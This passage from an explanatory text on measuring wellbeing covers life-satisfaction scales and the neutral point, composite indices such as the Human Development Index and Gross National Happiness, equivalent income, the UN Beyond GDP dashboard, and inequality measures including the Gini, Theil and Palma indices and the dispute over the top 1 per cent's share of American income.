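The memory correction is the weakest step. Prati and Senik assume that the error is the same after five years as after two weeks. They support this with their finding that people's errors in recalling their income were about the same size after two years as after one, but remembering a salary is different from remembering a feeling. They still find a rise when they set the error at 0.6 points, but at about 0.74 the shift in the scale would disappear.

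Prati and Senik, in *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, had earlier attributed the same kind of gap to biased memory. Using surveys of more than 60,000 adults in four countries, they found that happy people overstate how much their lives have improved, while unhappy people overstate how much theirs have got worse. This bias could also explain some of the fall in Ukraine.

### The neutral point

Even if everyone used one fixed scale with equal steps, locating the neutral point would remain a problem. This is the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Its location makes no difference when a government compares improvements, because a rise from 5 to 6 is one point wherever neutral lies. But it matters when a government values saving a life, because that means comparing the life with no life at all, which has no score.

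Suppose a treatment would give B another 40 years at 7 out of 10. For the same money, 150 other people could have therapy that raises each of them by one point for a year. One point of life satisfaction for one person for one year is called a WELLBY, so the therapy is worth 150 WELLBYs. The value of the treatment depends on the neutral point:

| Neutral point | Value of B's 40 years | Better choice |
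|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | Treatment |
| 2 | 200 | Treatment |
| 5 | 80 | Therapy |

A neutral point of 0 is convenient, but it implies that no life can be bad on balance, since nobody can score below 0. Setting it at 5, the middle of the scale, seems worse, because the average answer in Afghanistan is 1.4 and saving a typical Afghan's life would count as a loss. Most people with low scores presumably want to go on living, which is some evidence for a neutral point near the bottom of the scale. A desire theorist would give that evidence a lot of weight, but a hedonist might give it less, because people can want to live through years that contain more pain than pleasure.

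### Checks for users of the data

Anyone who relies on such scores can test how much the conclusion depends on these assumptions:

- Compare the share of each group at or above every score. If one group is never behind, uneven steps cannot reverse the ranking.
- If the lead changes hands, calculate the smallest C that reverses the result, and treat anything below 0.2 as fragile. Kaiser and Lepinteur provide free code for this.
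- Give trade-offs, such as the money needed to make up for unemployment, as a range for C up to 0.2.
- Add calibration questions to new surveys, and see whether the results change when some of them are left out.
- In surveys that run for years, ask people to rate their past as well as their present, and ask some of them again after two weeks to measure errors of memory.
- Repeat any comparison between saving and improving lives with several neutral points.

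## Combining income, health and other goods into one index

A government that distrusts survey scores can measure some of the things that make lives go well, such as income, health and schooling. It then has to decide whether lives have improved overall in years when one rises and another falls. It can do this with a composite index, which combines several indicators into one number. The best known is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme launched in 1990. Sen's capability approach inspired the index, which covers life expectancy, schooling and income per person.

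### From three indicators to one number

Anyone building such an index has to choose its dimensions, put them on a common scale, weight them and combine them. The choice of dimensions matters even before they are weighted. The Human Development Index, for example, does not include political freedom, so a government can jail its critics without lowering its country's score.

Years of life and dollars need a common scale before anyone can combine them. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the conversion, which places each indicator between a fixed minimum and maximum:

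score = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The bounds for life expectancy are 20 and 85 years, so a country with a life expectancy of 60 scores 40 ÷ 65, or 0.62. The income formula uses logarithms, with bounds of $100 and $75,000 a year, so each doubling of income adds about 0.10 to the score.

The bounds can act as hidden weights. If the maximum life expectancy were 150 instead of 85, an extra year would add half as much to the score.

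The stated weights in the Human Development Index are one third for each dimension. The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, traces this to the principle that weights should be equal if there is no reason to make them unequal. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls equal weighting transparent but "essentially arbitrary", and describes the alternatives. Statisticians can derive weights from patterns in the data, for instance by giving more weight to indicators that are correlated with each other. But a good can matter a great deal without being correlated with anything else, and such methods leave the value judgement unstated. Experts or the public can also set the weights through discussion, but the result then depends on who takes part and how the organisers frame the question.

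Weights can also come from people's own preferences, or from estimates of how strongly each good predicts life satisfaction. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the life satisfaction estimates depend on how evenly people space the points on the satisfaction scale, which makes them unreliable.

### The change of 2010

Until 2010 the Human Development Index was the arithmetic mean of a country's scores for health, education and income. Since then it has been the geometric mean, the cube root of their product. A country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an arithmetic mean of 0.70 and a geometric mean of about 0.62, so it ranks above a country that scores 0.68 on everything under the old method and below it under the new one.

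| | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.68, 0.68, 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The country with the more uneven scores ranks higher only under the old formula. Even under that formula, raising the weight of its worst dimension from 33 to just 37 per cent would have reversed the order.

The choice of formula also affects which improvements raise the index most. If the lopsided country adds 0.1 to any one score, its arithmetic mean rises to 0.73. Its geometric mean rises to 0.69 if it improves its worst score, but only to 0.65 if it improves one of the others.

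Francisco Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. Under the old formula, the three goods were perfect substitutes, so the value of more schooling did not depend on how much a country already had. Under the new formula, an improvement in one good counts for more when a country has less of it. The economists William Easterly and Laura Freschi had complained that multiplying made Africa look much worse than it should. Rodríguez answered that a method should be judged on its principles, not on how it affects a particular region's score.

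### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines income with life expectancy puts a price on time alive. Ravallion, in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculates it as the extra income a country would need to make up for one year less of life expectancy, keeping the index constant. With the geometric mean and the bounds above, the price for small changes is

price of a year = Y × ln(Y ÷ 100) ÷ (L − 20)

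where Y is yearly income per person and L is life expectancy. With the arithmetic mean, it is about a tenth of income everywhere. The table applies both formulas to a poor country and a rich one.

| | Income $1,000, life expectancy 60 | Income $50,000, life expectancy 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $102 | about $5,100 |
| Geometric mean | $58 | about $5,200 |

So the change of formula nearly halved the amount of income that the index treats as equal to a year of life in the poor country, and hardly changed it in the rich one. This amount falls further as income approaches the minimum. In a country with an income of $200 and a life expectancy of 45, growth of about 3 per cent would offset the loss of a year of life, so faster growth could raise the country's score even if life expectancy fell by a year.

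Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, argues that most users will not realise any of this. He also argues that the new index overvalues schooling, putting its value at many times what it returns in earnings.

The prices are less shocking than they look, because they are amounts per person for every year of life. Over 60 years, $58 a year adds up to about three and a half times the poor country's yearly income. The gap between the countries is harder to justify, because the price of a year is 90 times higher in the rich country, while income is only 50 times higher.

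According to *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (Ravallion 2010), Rodríguez replied that money values have no bearing on the index and that it is even incorrect to calculate them. Ravallion agreed that perfect substitution had been a fault, but pointed out that Rodríguez could not condemn the old index for its constant trade-offs and also hold that trade-offs are irrelevant. Ravallion seems right, because a finance minister trying to raise the country's score would have to choose between clinics and growth, and the formula would determine which choice raised the score more.

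Sudhir Anand objects to the new formula because he thinks a year of life should count the same in a rich country and a poor one. *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality* notes that only the old index meets this demand. Under the old index's arithmetic mean, an extra year adds 0.005 to any country's score. Under the new index's geometric mean, it adds 0.005 in the rich country above but less than 0.004 in the poor one, if their schooling scores are 0.9 and 0.4. But even the old index put a lower money price on a year in the poor country, since a dollar adds more to the score there. Someone who wants that price to be the same everywhere will therefore need a different formula from the one that meets Anand's demand.

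Ravallion proposed replacing the Human Development Index's formula with one from an existing family of indices. According to *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, those indices have more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but rank countries less sensibly.

### Counting what each person lacks

The Human Development Index averages each good over a whole country before combining the goods. Two countries with the same averages therefore get the same score, even if illness and poverty fall on the same people in one and on different people in the other. A separate inequality-adjusted version accounts for inequality in each good, but still treats the goods one at a time. A social welfare function combines the goods within each person's life first, since each u in the formula sums up one person's whole life.

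Sabina Alkire and James Foster's counting method also assesses each person before combining results across the population. It sets a minimum standard for each indicator, adds up the weights of the standards a person falls short of, and classes the person as poor if the total reaches a cutoff. For example, if there are four equally weighted standards and the cutoff is half the total weight, a person who misses two or more is poor.

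| Person | Standards missed | Deprivation score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Schooling, health care, clean water | 75% |
| B | Schooling, clean water | 50% |
| C | Electricity | 25% |
| D | None | 0% |
| E | None | 0% |

A and B are poor, so the share of people in poverty is 40 per cent. The average score among the poor, called the intensity of poverty, is 62.5 per cent. The index is the share times the intensity:

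0.40 × 0.625 = 0.25

If A gets clean water, the share stays at 40 per cent but the intensity falls to 50 per cent, so the index falls to 0.20, while a plain count of poor people would not change.

The same six shortfalls could be spread differently, with A lacking schooling and health care, B lacking schooling, C and D lacking clean water, and E lacking electricity. The national figure for each standard would be the same as before, and so would any index built from those figures. But only A would now be poor, and the counting index would drop from 0.25 to 0.10.

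The United Nations Development Programme and the University of Oxford use this counting method for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which has ten indicators of health, education and living standards and covers more than 100 countries, mostly developing ones. It classes people as poor if they fall short on at least a third of the weighted indicators. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) report in *What Multidimensional Measures of Poverty and Well-being Add to Dashboards and Composite Indices* that more than 50 national statistics offices have adopted their own versions. They list eight criteria for a good measure and conclude that counting meets all of them, while dashboards and composite indices fail to meet several. Two of them invented the method, so it is unsurprising that it meets their criteria, but the criterion about overlapping shortfalls is hard to dispute.

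A drawback of the cutoffs is that the index misses some improvements. If the standard for schooling is six years and A's education goes from two years to five, the index does not change. It also does not change if C gets electricity, because C was not poor to begin with. Alkire, Evans and Foster see an advantage in ignoring what people who are not poor lack, since a person may miss one standard by choice. Someone who taught themselves at home, for example, might fail the schooling standard without being poor in any sense. But this is no advantage for C, who simply has no electricity.

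### Gross National Happiness

Bhutan's government has used the same method since 2010 to measure how many people are doing well. Its Gross National Happiness index has 33 indicators in nine equally weighted domains: health, education, living standards, governance, environment, time use, culture, community and psychological wellbeing. Each indicator has a sufficiency level. People who reach it in less than 50 per cent of the indicators, by weight, count as unhappy. Those between 50 per cent and two thirds count as narrowly happy, those from two thirds up to 77 per cent as moderately happy, and those at 77 per cent or above as deeply happy. The government directs its efforts at everyone below the two-thirds threshold.

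The index uses "happy" in an unusual sense. Psychological wellbeing, which includes people's emotions and life satisfaction, makes up one ninth of the total, so somebody who falls short on all of it but has enough of everything else scores 89 per cent and counts as deeply happy. In domains that mix subjective and objective indicators, the designers also gave the subjective ones less weight, because people's standards of judgement shift over time.

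Alkire and colleagues report that in 2022, people in some of Bhutan's poorer regions scored higher on the index than people in its prosperous towns, largely because of stronger communities, cultural practices and surroundings. An index of only income, health and schooling would probably have put the towns first. The government uses results from the nine-domain index to screen policies and divide money between districts, so the choice to weight the domains equally affects both decisions.

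### Equivalent income

Counting methods apply one set of weights to everybody, though people differ in what they care about. Equivalent income lets the weights vary. It is the income which, with good health and other reference conditions, a person would find as good as their actual life. In a simple version of Fleurbaey's formula, with health as the only good besides income, it is

equivalent income = actual income × e^(k(h − h*))

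Here h is the person's health from 0 to 1, h* is the reference level, and k measures how much the person cares about health. If k is 2, a 0.1 improvement in health is worth about 22 per cent more income to the person.

A has an income of 10 thousand and an untreated back. If A's health is 0.7, the reference level is 1 and k is 2, A's equivalent income is 5.5 thousand, which means A would be just as content with 5.5 thousand and a good back as with life today. Calculating this requires knowing how A would trade money against health, but not comparing A's feelings with E's. This is an advantage over averaging life satisfaction, in which A's cheerful 8 out of 10 counts as much as E's.

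Adaptation can still distort equivalent income. If A has become so resigned to the pain that k is only 0.5, A's equivalent income rises to 8.6 thousand, which makes A look better off.

Transfer looks better when measured by equivalent income than by actual income. If A spends 3 of the extra 8 thousand on effective treatment, A has good health and 15 thousand left, a gain of 9.5 thousand in equivalent income. But if the other four are healthy throughout, mean equivalent income still falls by 1.7 thousand under Transfer and rises by 10 thousand under Growth. Putting a value on A's back problem changes the size of A's gain, but an average still gives that gain no more weight than an equal gain to someone richer.

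Critics object to the reference values. Suppose C has an income of 30 thousand and D has an income of 40 thousand. Their knees are equally bad, which puts the health of each at 0.6. C likes reading and has a k of 1. Hillwalking was D's greatest pleasure, and D has a k of 2.

| Reference level of health | C's equivalent income | D's equivalent income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (good knees) | 20.1 | 18.0 |
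| 0.6 (bad knees) | 30 | 40 |

D is worse off than C if the reference is good health, but C is worse off if the reference is bad knees. The choice of reference therefore determines which of them a government would help if it wants to help the worse-off person, even though each person's life is the same in both cases.

Fleurbaey recommends "good" or "normal" reference values, so that the measure corrects a person's income for what they lack. This is sensible, but the results can still be awkward. D has more money than C and the same health, yet counts as worse off because D minds poor health more. Anyone who respects people's own priorities can accept this, but an objective list theorist would find it perverse.

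### Thirty-one indicators and no headline

In May 2026 the UN expert group published *Counting What Counts* in response to governments that had asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. It had consulted over 6,000 organisations, according to the University of Oxford's *How should we measure progress in the 21st century* (2026). The group proposed a dashboard with four components, which shows indicators side by side without combining them.

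| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current wellbeing | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Gini coefficient, wealth share of the richest 1 per cent, Multidimensional Poverty Index |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, environmental assets |

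Nearly half of the 31 indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which countries already report on. Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari explain that the group kept the list short to avoid overburdening national statistical offices.

The UN expert group also wanted a headline number, because a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another worsens. After long discussion, its members could not agree on one and printed two options as illustrations.

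One option is household disposable income per person, adjusted for inequality. The adjustment would raise the figure for countries more equal than a fixed reference level, the global median in a base year, and lower it for less equal ones. The data for this already exist. The other option starts from that adjusted income and reduces it for each shortfall in health, environmental quality or other goods, much as equivalent income does. The weights would come from people's preferences. Researchers have usable estimates for life expectancy but not yet for several of the other goods.

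### One number, several or none

Fleurbaey, who advised the group, had argued in January 2026 that a dashboard only postpones the choice of a ranking. A dashboard might show mean income and the number of people living on less than 15 thousand. The mean is 12 thousand higher under Growth than under Transfer, but only Transfer lifts A over the 15 thousand line. A minister who picks Transfer has judged that lifting A over the line is worth at least 12 thousand of mean income. If the minister later refuses to give up 5 thousand of mean income for the same result in the same circumstances, the two decisions conflict. A minister who avoids such conflicts is following an unwritten ranking, which one could write down as a formula.

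Fleurbaey does not conclude that everyone should use one index. People disagree about how to compare lives and about how much priority the worse off should have, so each reasonable school of thought should have an index of its own, with a dashboard that breaks the number down into its causes. He names four schools:

- Egalitarians would look at the living conditions of the worst off, while prioritarians would give them extra weight.
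- Libertarians would look at how much of their market income people keep.
- Meritocrats would compare groups from different backgrounds and ignore inequality within each group.
- Utilitarians would add up subjective wellbeing, in practice by averaging life satisfaction.

The egalitarian, libertarian and utilitarian indices rank the policies for the five-person society differently. An egalitarian index based on income favours Transfer, because only Transfer helps A. If today's incomes are what the market pays, E keeps only 76 per cent of that under Transfer, so E is the worst-off person on the libertarian index, which ranks Transfer last. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to anyone's life satisfaction, the utilitarian index ranks the two policies about equally.

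Publishing several indices would show that the dispute over Growth and Transfer is about values. The government would still have to decide what to do when the indices rank the policies differently, and four numbers side by side amount to a small dashboard. Some decisions don't need a full ranking. If one policy does at least as well as another on all 31 indicators and better on some, the government can rank it higher without choosing weights. Parties with different rankings can also agree on a particular budget without agreeing on a formula.

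Dashboards can also draw on separate sources for different groups, such as data on birth weights and on young people without work, which no single survey of individuals would cover. A health ministry learns more from health figures than from a national score. The expert group doubts that numbers can capture wrongs such as torture, so it asks for safeguards and monitoring alongside the indicators. An index that included torture would imply that enough extra income could make up for it.

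The strongest practical complaint about dashboards is that people ignore them. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing Beyond GDP*, blame the number and variety of the Sustainable Development Goal indicators for their failure to rival GDP. With so many figures to choose from, a government can also nearly always find one that has improved. But a single number doesn't guarantee influence. Samans and colleagues concede that the Human Development Index hasn't displaced GDP either, after more than three decades.

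The European Commission has tried publishing two layers of indicators together with a set of summary indices, in a pilot system that Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe.

UN member states have not yet decided whether to adopt a headline number. Spain gathered more than 160 submissions over the summer of 2026, and a paper setting out the elements of a possible agreement went to governments on 4 September. According to the paper, some want no headline number, some want a few and others want a single composite index. On 10 November the United Nations (2026) announced that talks were resuming under Spain and Malaysia, with consultations first and then negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Some countries are already acting without a resolution. Mexico has mapped 21 of the 31 indicators, and the United Kingdom tracks 59 of its own.

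## Measuring how unequally income and wealth are shared

Two of the 31 indicators on the UN expert group's dashboard, the Gini coefficient and the wealth share of the richest 1 per cent, measure inequality. Kuznets complained in 1934 that a national income total does not show who receives the income. Inequality measures show how income or wealth is shared, but most of them ignore the size of the total.

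### From five incomes to one number

The usual starting point is the Lorenz curve, which the American economist Max Lorenz introduced in 1905. It shows what share of all income goes to the poorest fifth of people, the poorest two fifths, and so on. In the five-person society, each person is one fifth of the population.

| | If all were equal | Today | Growth | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% | 4% | 9% |
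| A and B | 40% | 15% | 12% | 22% |
| A to C | 60% | 30% | 24% | 39% |
| A to D | 80% | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| All five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On a graph, equal incomes give a straight diagonal line, and unequal incomes give a curve that sags below it. The Gini coefficient, which the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published in 1912, is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. (With only five people it cannot exceed 0.8.)

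The same number comes from comparing every person with every other:

G = (sum of the income gaps between all pairs of people) ÷ (n² × mean income)

Today the income gaps between the ten possible pairs of the five people add up to 400, so the Gini is 400 ÷ (25 × 40), or 0.40. Under Growth it is 580 ÷ (25 × 50), or 0.46, and under Transfer it is 264 ÷ (25 × 38), or 0.28. If less inequality is better, the Gini ranks Transfer first and Growth last, the reverse of their order by mean income.

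But Growth takes nothing from anyone and is a Pareto improvement on Today. A government that used the Gini as its welfare measure would still reject it. The same government would have a reason to destroy 60 thousand of E's income and give the others nothing, because the Gini would then fall to 0.23, lower than under Transfer. Even someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself can object to using the Gini this way, because it leaves out everything else that matters.

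### Two societies with the same Gini

Suppose the five people in another society, Northland, have incomes of 2, 14, 44, 62 and 78 thousand. The mean is 40 thousand and the Gini is 0.40, both the same as Today's. But Northland's two poorest people have 8 per cent of the income, compared with 15 per cent in Today, and its richest person has 39 per cent, compared with 50 per cent. Someone worried about destitution would prefer Today's distribution, while someone worried that one rich person could buy an election might prefer Northland's.

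The two Lorenz curves cross. Northland's is lower over the poorest two fifths, meets Today's at the three-fifths mark, and is higher after that. The Gini depends only on the total area between the curve and the line of equality, so these differences cancel out.

Clementi, Gallegati and colleagues (2019), in *Mis-measurement of inequality*, call the Gini insufficient because it cannot show whether incomes are more unequal within the richer part of a population or within the poorer part. They recommend the little-known Zanardi index, which compares inequality in the two parts.

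### Conditions for a good measure

Researchers have devised more than 50 inequality indices, according to *Beyond the Gini index*. Economists narrow the field by asking which conditions an index meets:

- Anonymity: if two people swap incomes, inequality stays the same.
- The transfer principle: inequality falls when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them.
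- Scale independence: multiplying every income by the same number changes nothing.
- Population independence: adding an exact copy of every person changes nothing, so large and small countries are comparable.
- Decomposability: total inequality is the sum of inequality within groups, such as regions, and inequality between them.

The Gini meets the first four. The Theil index, devised by the Dutch economist Henri Theil, meets all five. To calculate it, take the following quantity for each person and average the results:

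(x ÷ μ) × ln(x ÷ μ)

Here x is the person's income and μ is the mean. As *Income distribution and health* explains, researchers can use the index to measure how much inequality comes from differences within groups and how much from differences between them. If A, B and C live in the countryside and D and E in the city, about two thirds of today's Theil index comes from the gap between average rural and urban incomes. The Gini can be split neatly into these two parts only when the groups' incomes do not overlap, which is rare in real regions. A country's Gini can even rise while the Gini within every region falls and no region's average income changes.

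The Palma ratio divides the income share of the richest 10 per cent by that of the poorest 40 per cent. Quartz's *The main metric economists use to measure inequality is deeply flawed* explains why the ratio leaves out the people in between. They typically receive about half of a country's income, so countries differ mostly in how the top and the bottom divide the other half. An even simpler measure, the top share, is the percentage of income that goes to the richest 10 or 1 per cent.

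The Palma ratio and the top share are easy to understand, but they meet the transfer principle only in part. If B gives A 5 thousand, the Gini falls from 0.40 to 0.39, but the other two measures don't change because the money stays among the poorest 40 per cent.

The Gini also falls to 0.39 if E gives D 5 thousand. For a transfer of a given size, the fall depends on how many places separate the giver and receiver when people are ranked by income, not on the gap between their incomes. Most people in a real country have middling incomes, so two people whose incomes differ by 10 thousand usually have many more people between them in the middle of the ranking than near the top. The Gini is therefore most sensitive to transfers in the middle. The Theil index, by contrast, falls by about 0.02 when E gives to D and by only 0.01 when B gives to A. Choosing between the two indices therefore partly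 means choosing which transfers matter most, though neither formula makes that obvious. The Atkinson index makes this choice explicit through its parameter ε.

When one Lorenz curve is above another all the way along, every measure that meets the first four conditions ranks the distribution with the higher curve as more equal. Transfer's curve is above Today's and Growth's is below it, so all such measures rank Transfer as the most equal of the three and Growth as the least. When curves cross, as Today's and Northland's do, the measures can disagree. The table uses the richest fifth instead of the richest tenth because there are only five people.

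| | Today | Growth | Transfer | Northland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Theil index | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Top share | 50% | 56% | 40% | 39% |
| Palma-style ratio | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

Northland is the most equal of the four by its top share and the most unequal by its Palma-style ratio. A politician could therefore use accurate figures either to praise it or to condemn it.

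### Ratios and gaps

Scale independence has the practical advantage that switching from pounds to pence leaves measured inequality unchanged. It also means that if everyone's income doubled, measured inequality would stay the same, although the gap between A and E would grow from 90 to 180 thousand. Measures with this property are called relative. Absolute measures respond to the gaps themselves. One example, the Gini multiplied by the mean, would rise from 16 to 32 thousand after the doubling.

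If everyone received an extra 10 thousand instead, the gaps and the absolute measure would stay the same, but the ordinary Gini would fall to 0.32.

The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates average income at about €125 a day in North America and Oceania and €10 a day in Sub-Saharan Africa, after adjusting for prices. If both grew by 10 per cent, the ratio between them would not change, but one average person would gain €12.50 a day and the other €1. People may agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether such growth increases inequality, because some judge it by the ratio and others by the gap. The gap matters most where people compete for the same things, as when rich buyers bid up the price of a town's houses.

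Irarrázaval (2026), in *The Hidden Great Levelling*, questions scale independence on different grounds. People need a minimum income to survive, so the rich in a very poor society cannot take much of the total without starving everyone else. An elite can therefore take nearly everything it could and still have only a modest share of total income. To account for this, Irarrázaval measures shares of the surplus, the income left after subsistence. Across 48 countries, the richest 1 per cent now receive on average 18 per cent of national income, the same as in 1820, but their share of the surplus has fallen from 53 to 19 per cent.

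If each person needs 10 thousand to survive, E has 50 per cent of today's income but 60 per cent of the surplus. If all incomes doubled, E would still have half the income, but 54 per cent of the surplus. The measure depends heavily on the subsistence level chosen, and estimates of what people needed to survive in 1820 are bound to be rough.

### Whose income, and which income

Even when the measure is fixed, estimates of inequality depend on the data. *Measuring Income and Income Inequality* (Clarke and Kopczuk, 2025) compares eleven published series for the United States. In recent years, the richest 1 per cent's share of income ranges from less than 9 per cent to almost 25 per cent, depending on the series.

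Some of the range comes from what the researchers count as income. The standard ideal, named after the economists Robert Haig and Henry Simons, is what a person consumes in a year plus any change in their wealth. On that definition, E's income is higher when E's shares go up, but tax returns record the gain only after E sells them. Unpaid work might count too, since cooking dinner at home saves the price of a restaurant meal. Clarke and Kopczuk cite an estimate that household work would have added more than 25 per cent to American GDP in 2020. The World Inequality Lab estimates that women's hourly income worldwide is 61 per cent of men's for paid work alone, and 32 per cent when unpaid hours are included.

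Taxes and benefits also affect measured inequality. If the 10 thousand that Transfer loses is spent on running costs, the five people's incomes have a Gini of 0.40 before taxes and benefits and 0.28 after them. The World Inequality Lab finds that taxes and benefits reduce income gaps by more than 30 per cent in Europe and in North America and Oceania. Income before tax is therefore a poor guide to what people have to live on, though it may be the better guide to how unequally the labour market pays them.

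Another choice is between counting people separately and counting them by household. If E married A and they shared their money equally, each would have 55 thousand, and the Gini would fall from 0.40 to 0.19 without anyone's earnings changing. If E married D instead, it would fall only to 0.34. Inequality between households therefore depends on who lives with whom. Counting individuals avoids this, but it treats a parent who stays at home with a rich spouse as having no income.

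Measuring income in a single year can also mislead. Suppose A to E take turns in the five positions, spending ten years in each. The Gini is 0.40 every year, but all five earn the same total over fifty years. No real society is like that, but some of the poor in any year are students who will earn well later, and some of the rich have just received a one-off bonus. Clarke and Kopczuk do not consider a 20-year-old student's low income necessarily unfair.

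Wealth is much more concentrated than income. According to the World Inequality Lab, the richest 10 per cent of the world's people receive more than half of its income and own three quarters of its wealth. The poorest half receive less than 10 per cent of the income and own 2 per cent of the wealth. The richest 0.001 per cent, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorest half. Their share of world wealth has grown from almost 4 per cent in 1995 to over 6 per cent.

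Comparisons with the bottom half are striking partly because so many people own almost nothing and some owe more than they own. A newly qualified doctor with large student debts may be among the poorest people in the world by wealth while earning more than most others in that group, and enough debt in a population can push its wealth Gini above 1. The data are also incomplete, and the World Inequality Lab acknowledges that some of the largest economies still withhold their tax statistics.

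### The dispute over America's top 1 per cent

Two teams of economists have used American tax data to measure the top 1 per cent's share of income and reached very different results. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find that the share has risen steeply since 1979. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, find a much smaller rise before tax and hardly any after tax. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) replied in August with *Income Inequality in the United States: A Comment*.

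| Top 1 per cent's share of national income | Piketty and colleagues | Auten and Splinter |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax, 2019 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| Rise before tax, 1979–2019 | 8.2 points | 4.4 points |
| Rise after tax, 1979–2019 | 6.6 points | 1.4 points |

The teams also disagree about the poorer half of the population. Auten and Splinter estimate that its average pre-tax income, adjusted for inflation, grew by more than a third over those forty years. It barely changed in Piketty, Saez and Zucman's earlier estimates. *Measuring Income Inequality*, by Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe, compares the teams' figures for the top 1 per cent's share of after-tax income, going back to 1960. Between then and 2019, the share rose from 9 to 15 per cent on Piketty, Saez and Zucman's figures and from 8 to 9 per cent on Auten and Splinter's.

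Both sides accept that the income people report on their tax returns has become much more concentrated. But those returns cover only about 60 per cent of national income, and each team has to make assumptions about who receives the rest.

Auten and Splinter argue that raw tax data exaggerate the rise in the top share of income. Marriage has declined much more among people on low and middle incomes than among the rich. Single people file separate returns, so the number of returns has grown, and the top 1 per cent of returns now covers a larger part of the population. A tax reform in 1986 also encouraged business owners to report profits on their personal returns instead of keeping them inside a company. About a third of the rise in the top share of reported income between 1962 and 2019 came in the years just before and after that reform.

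Piketty and colleagues trace about three quarters of the disagreement to eight decisions about income that does not appear on personal tax returns. The largest concerns depreciation, the amount that businesses deduct from their profits as equipment and buildings wear out. American tax law lets them deduct it faster than the wear actually happens, so some real profit goes untaxed. In 2019 this untaxed profit came to $411 billion for partnerships, which include many property and oil firms, or 2.2 per cent of national income. Piketty and colleagues assign 65 per cent of it to the top 1 per cent. Auten and Splinter's method assigns them 11 per cent, because it gives most of the money to people who run small businesses on their own. The effect on the top share is

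2.2% × (0.65 − 0.11) = 1.2 percentage points

Piketty and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. They calculate from official accounts that partnerships accounted for all of the excess depreciation, and the top 1 per cent still receives between 55 and 72 per cent of it under the other assumptions they tried.

The dispute over government spending is different because better data would not resolve it. Nobody can observe how much defence, for example, each citizen consumes. Auten and Splinter treat half of government spending on services such as defence, police and schools as income that everyone receives equally, worth $4,500 a person in 2019. Piketty and colleagues allocate all of this spending in proportion to other income, which leaves inequality unchanged. This choice alone accounts for 1.4 percentage points of the difference in the top share after tax. Piketty and colleagues accept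 that the disagreements about income after tax are matters of definition.

Replying to earlier criticism, Auten and Splinter wrote that alternative assumptions change their top income shares little (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter*, 2023). Piketty and colleagues object that many small choices add up when they all shift the results in the same direction. They think a register linking every American business to its ultimate owners would improve the estimates most. Clarke and Kopczuk decline to call any of the series right or wrong, because the series measure different kinds of income for different units.

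Both teams find that the top share before tax has risen, so readers can rely on that finding. But any claim that American inequality after tax has soared or stayed flat depends on which team's assumptions one accepts.

### Inequality at the top and at the bottom

Studies of whether inequality harms health or increases crime have produced conflicting results. Blesch, Hauser and Jachimowicz (2022), in *Measuring inequality beyond the Gini coefficient may clarify conflicting findings*, suspected that using the Gini was part of the reason. They tested how well 17 mathematical models could reproduce the income distributions of 3,056 American counties. Models with a single parameter, which carry the same information as the Gini, consistently did worse than models with several. In a one-parameter model, two counties with the same Gini must have the same Lorenz curve, so Today and Northland would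 look identical.

The best model had two parameters. Known as the Ortega model, it gives the income share of the poorest fraction p of the population as

L(p) = p^α × (1 − (1 − p)^β)

A higher α means a smaller share for people at the bottom, and a lower β means a larger share for those at the top. Today's incomes fit the formula well when α and β are both about 0.5. Northland's fit it roughly when α is 1.4 and β is 1, which means that both the poorest and the richest have smaller shares there than they do today.

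Blesch and colleagues then compared the two parameters with 100 outcomes in areas such as health, crime and social mobility. The parameters' correlations with these outcomes often differed significantly from the Gini's, sometimes running in the opposite direction. This could explain why earlier studies had conflicting results, but correlations across counties do not show that either kind of inequality causes the outcomes. With 100 outcomes, some differences would also arise by chance.

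The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In a University of Exeter news release about the study, the researchers suggest higher taxes on top incomes where inequality is concentrated at the top, and a higher minimum wage where it is concentrated at the bottom. A minister who saw only that a county's Gini was 0.40 would not know which policy to try.

### How people read the figures

The choice of measure also affects how people react to inequality. In 2024, pre-tax income in the United States had a Gini coefficient of 0.59, and the richest 10 per cent received 46 per cent of it. Both figures describe the same distribution, and Siniakova, Sund and van der Weele (2026), in *The Metric is the Message?*, tested whether people respond to them in the same way.

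Researchers showed 1,246 Americans the same graphs of the income distributions of six countries, two of them invented. One group saw only the graphs, while each of the other four groups also saw one inequality measure in the corner. Participants rated how unequal and how fair each distribution was. They then chose a tax rate for ten workers whose pay would follow that distribution, with the revenue shared equally among the workers. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision with real workers and money.

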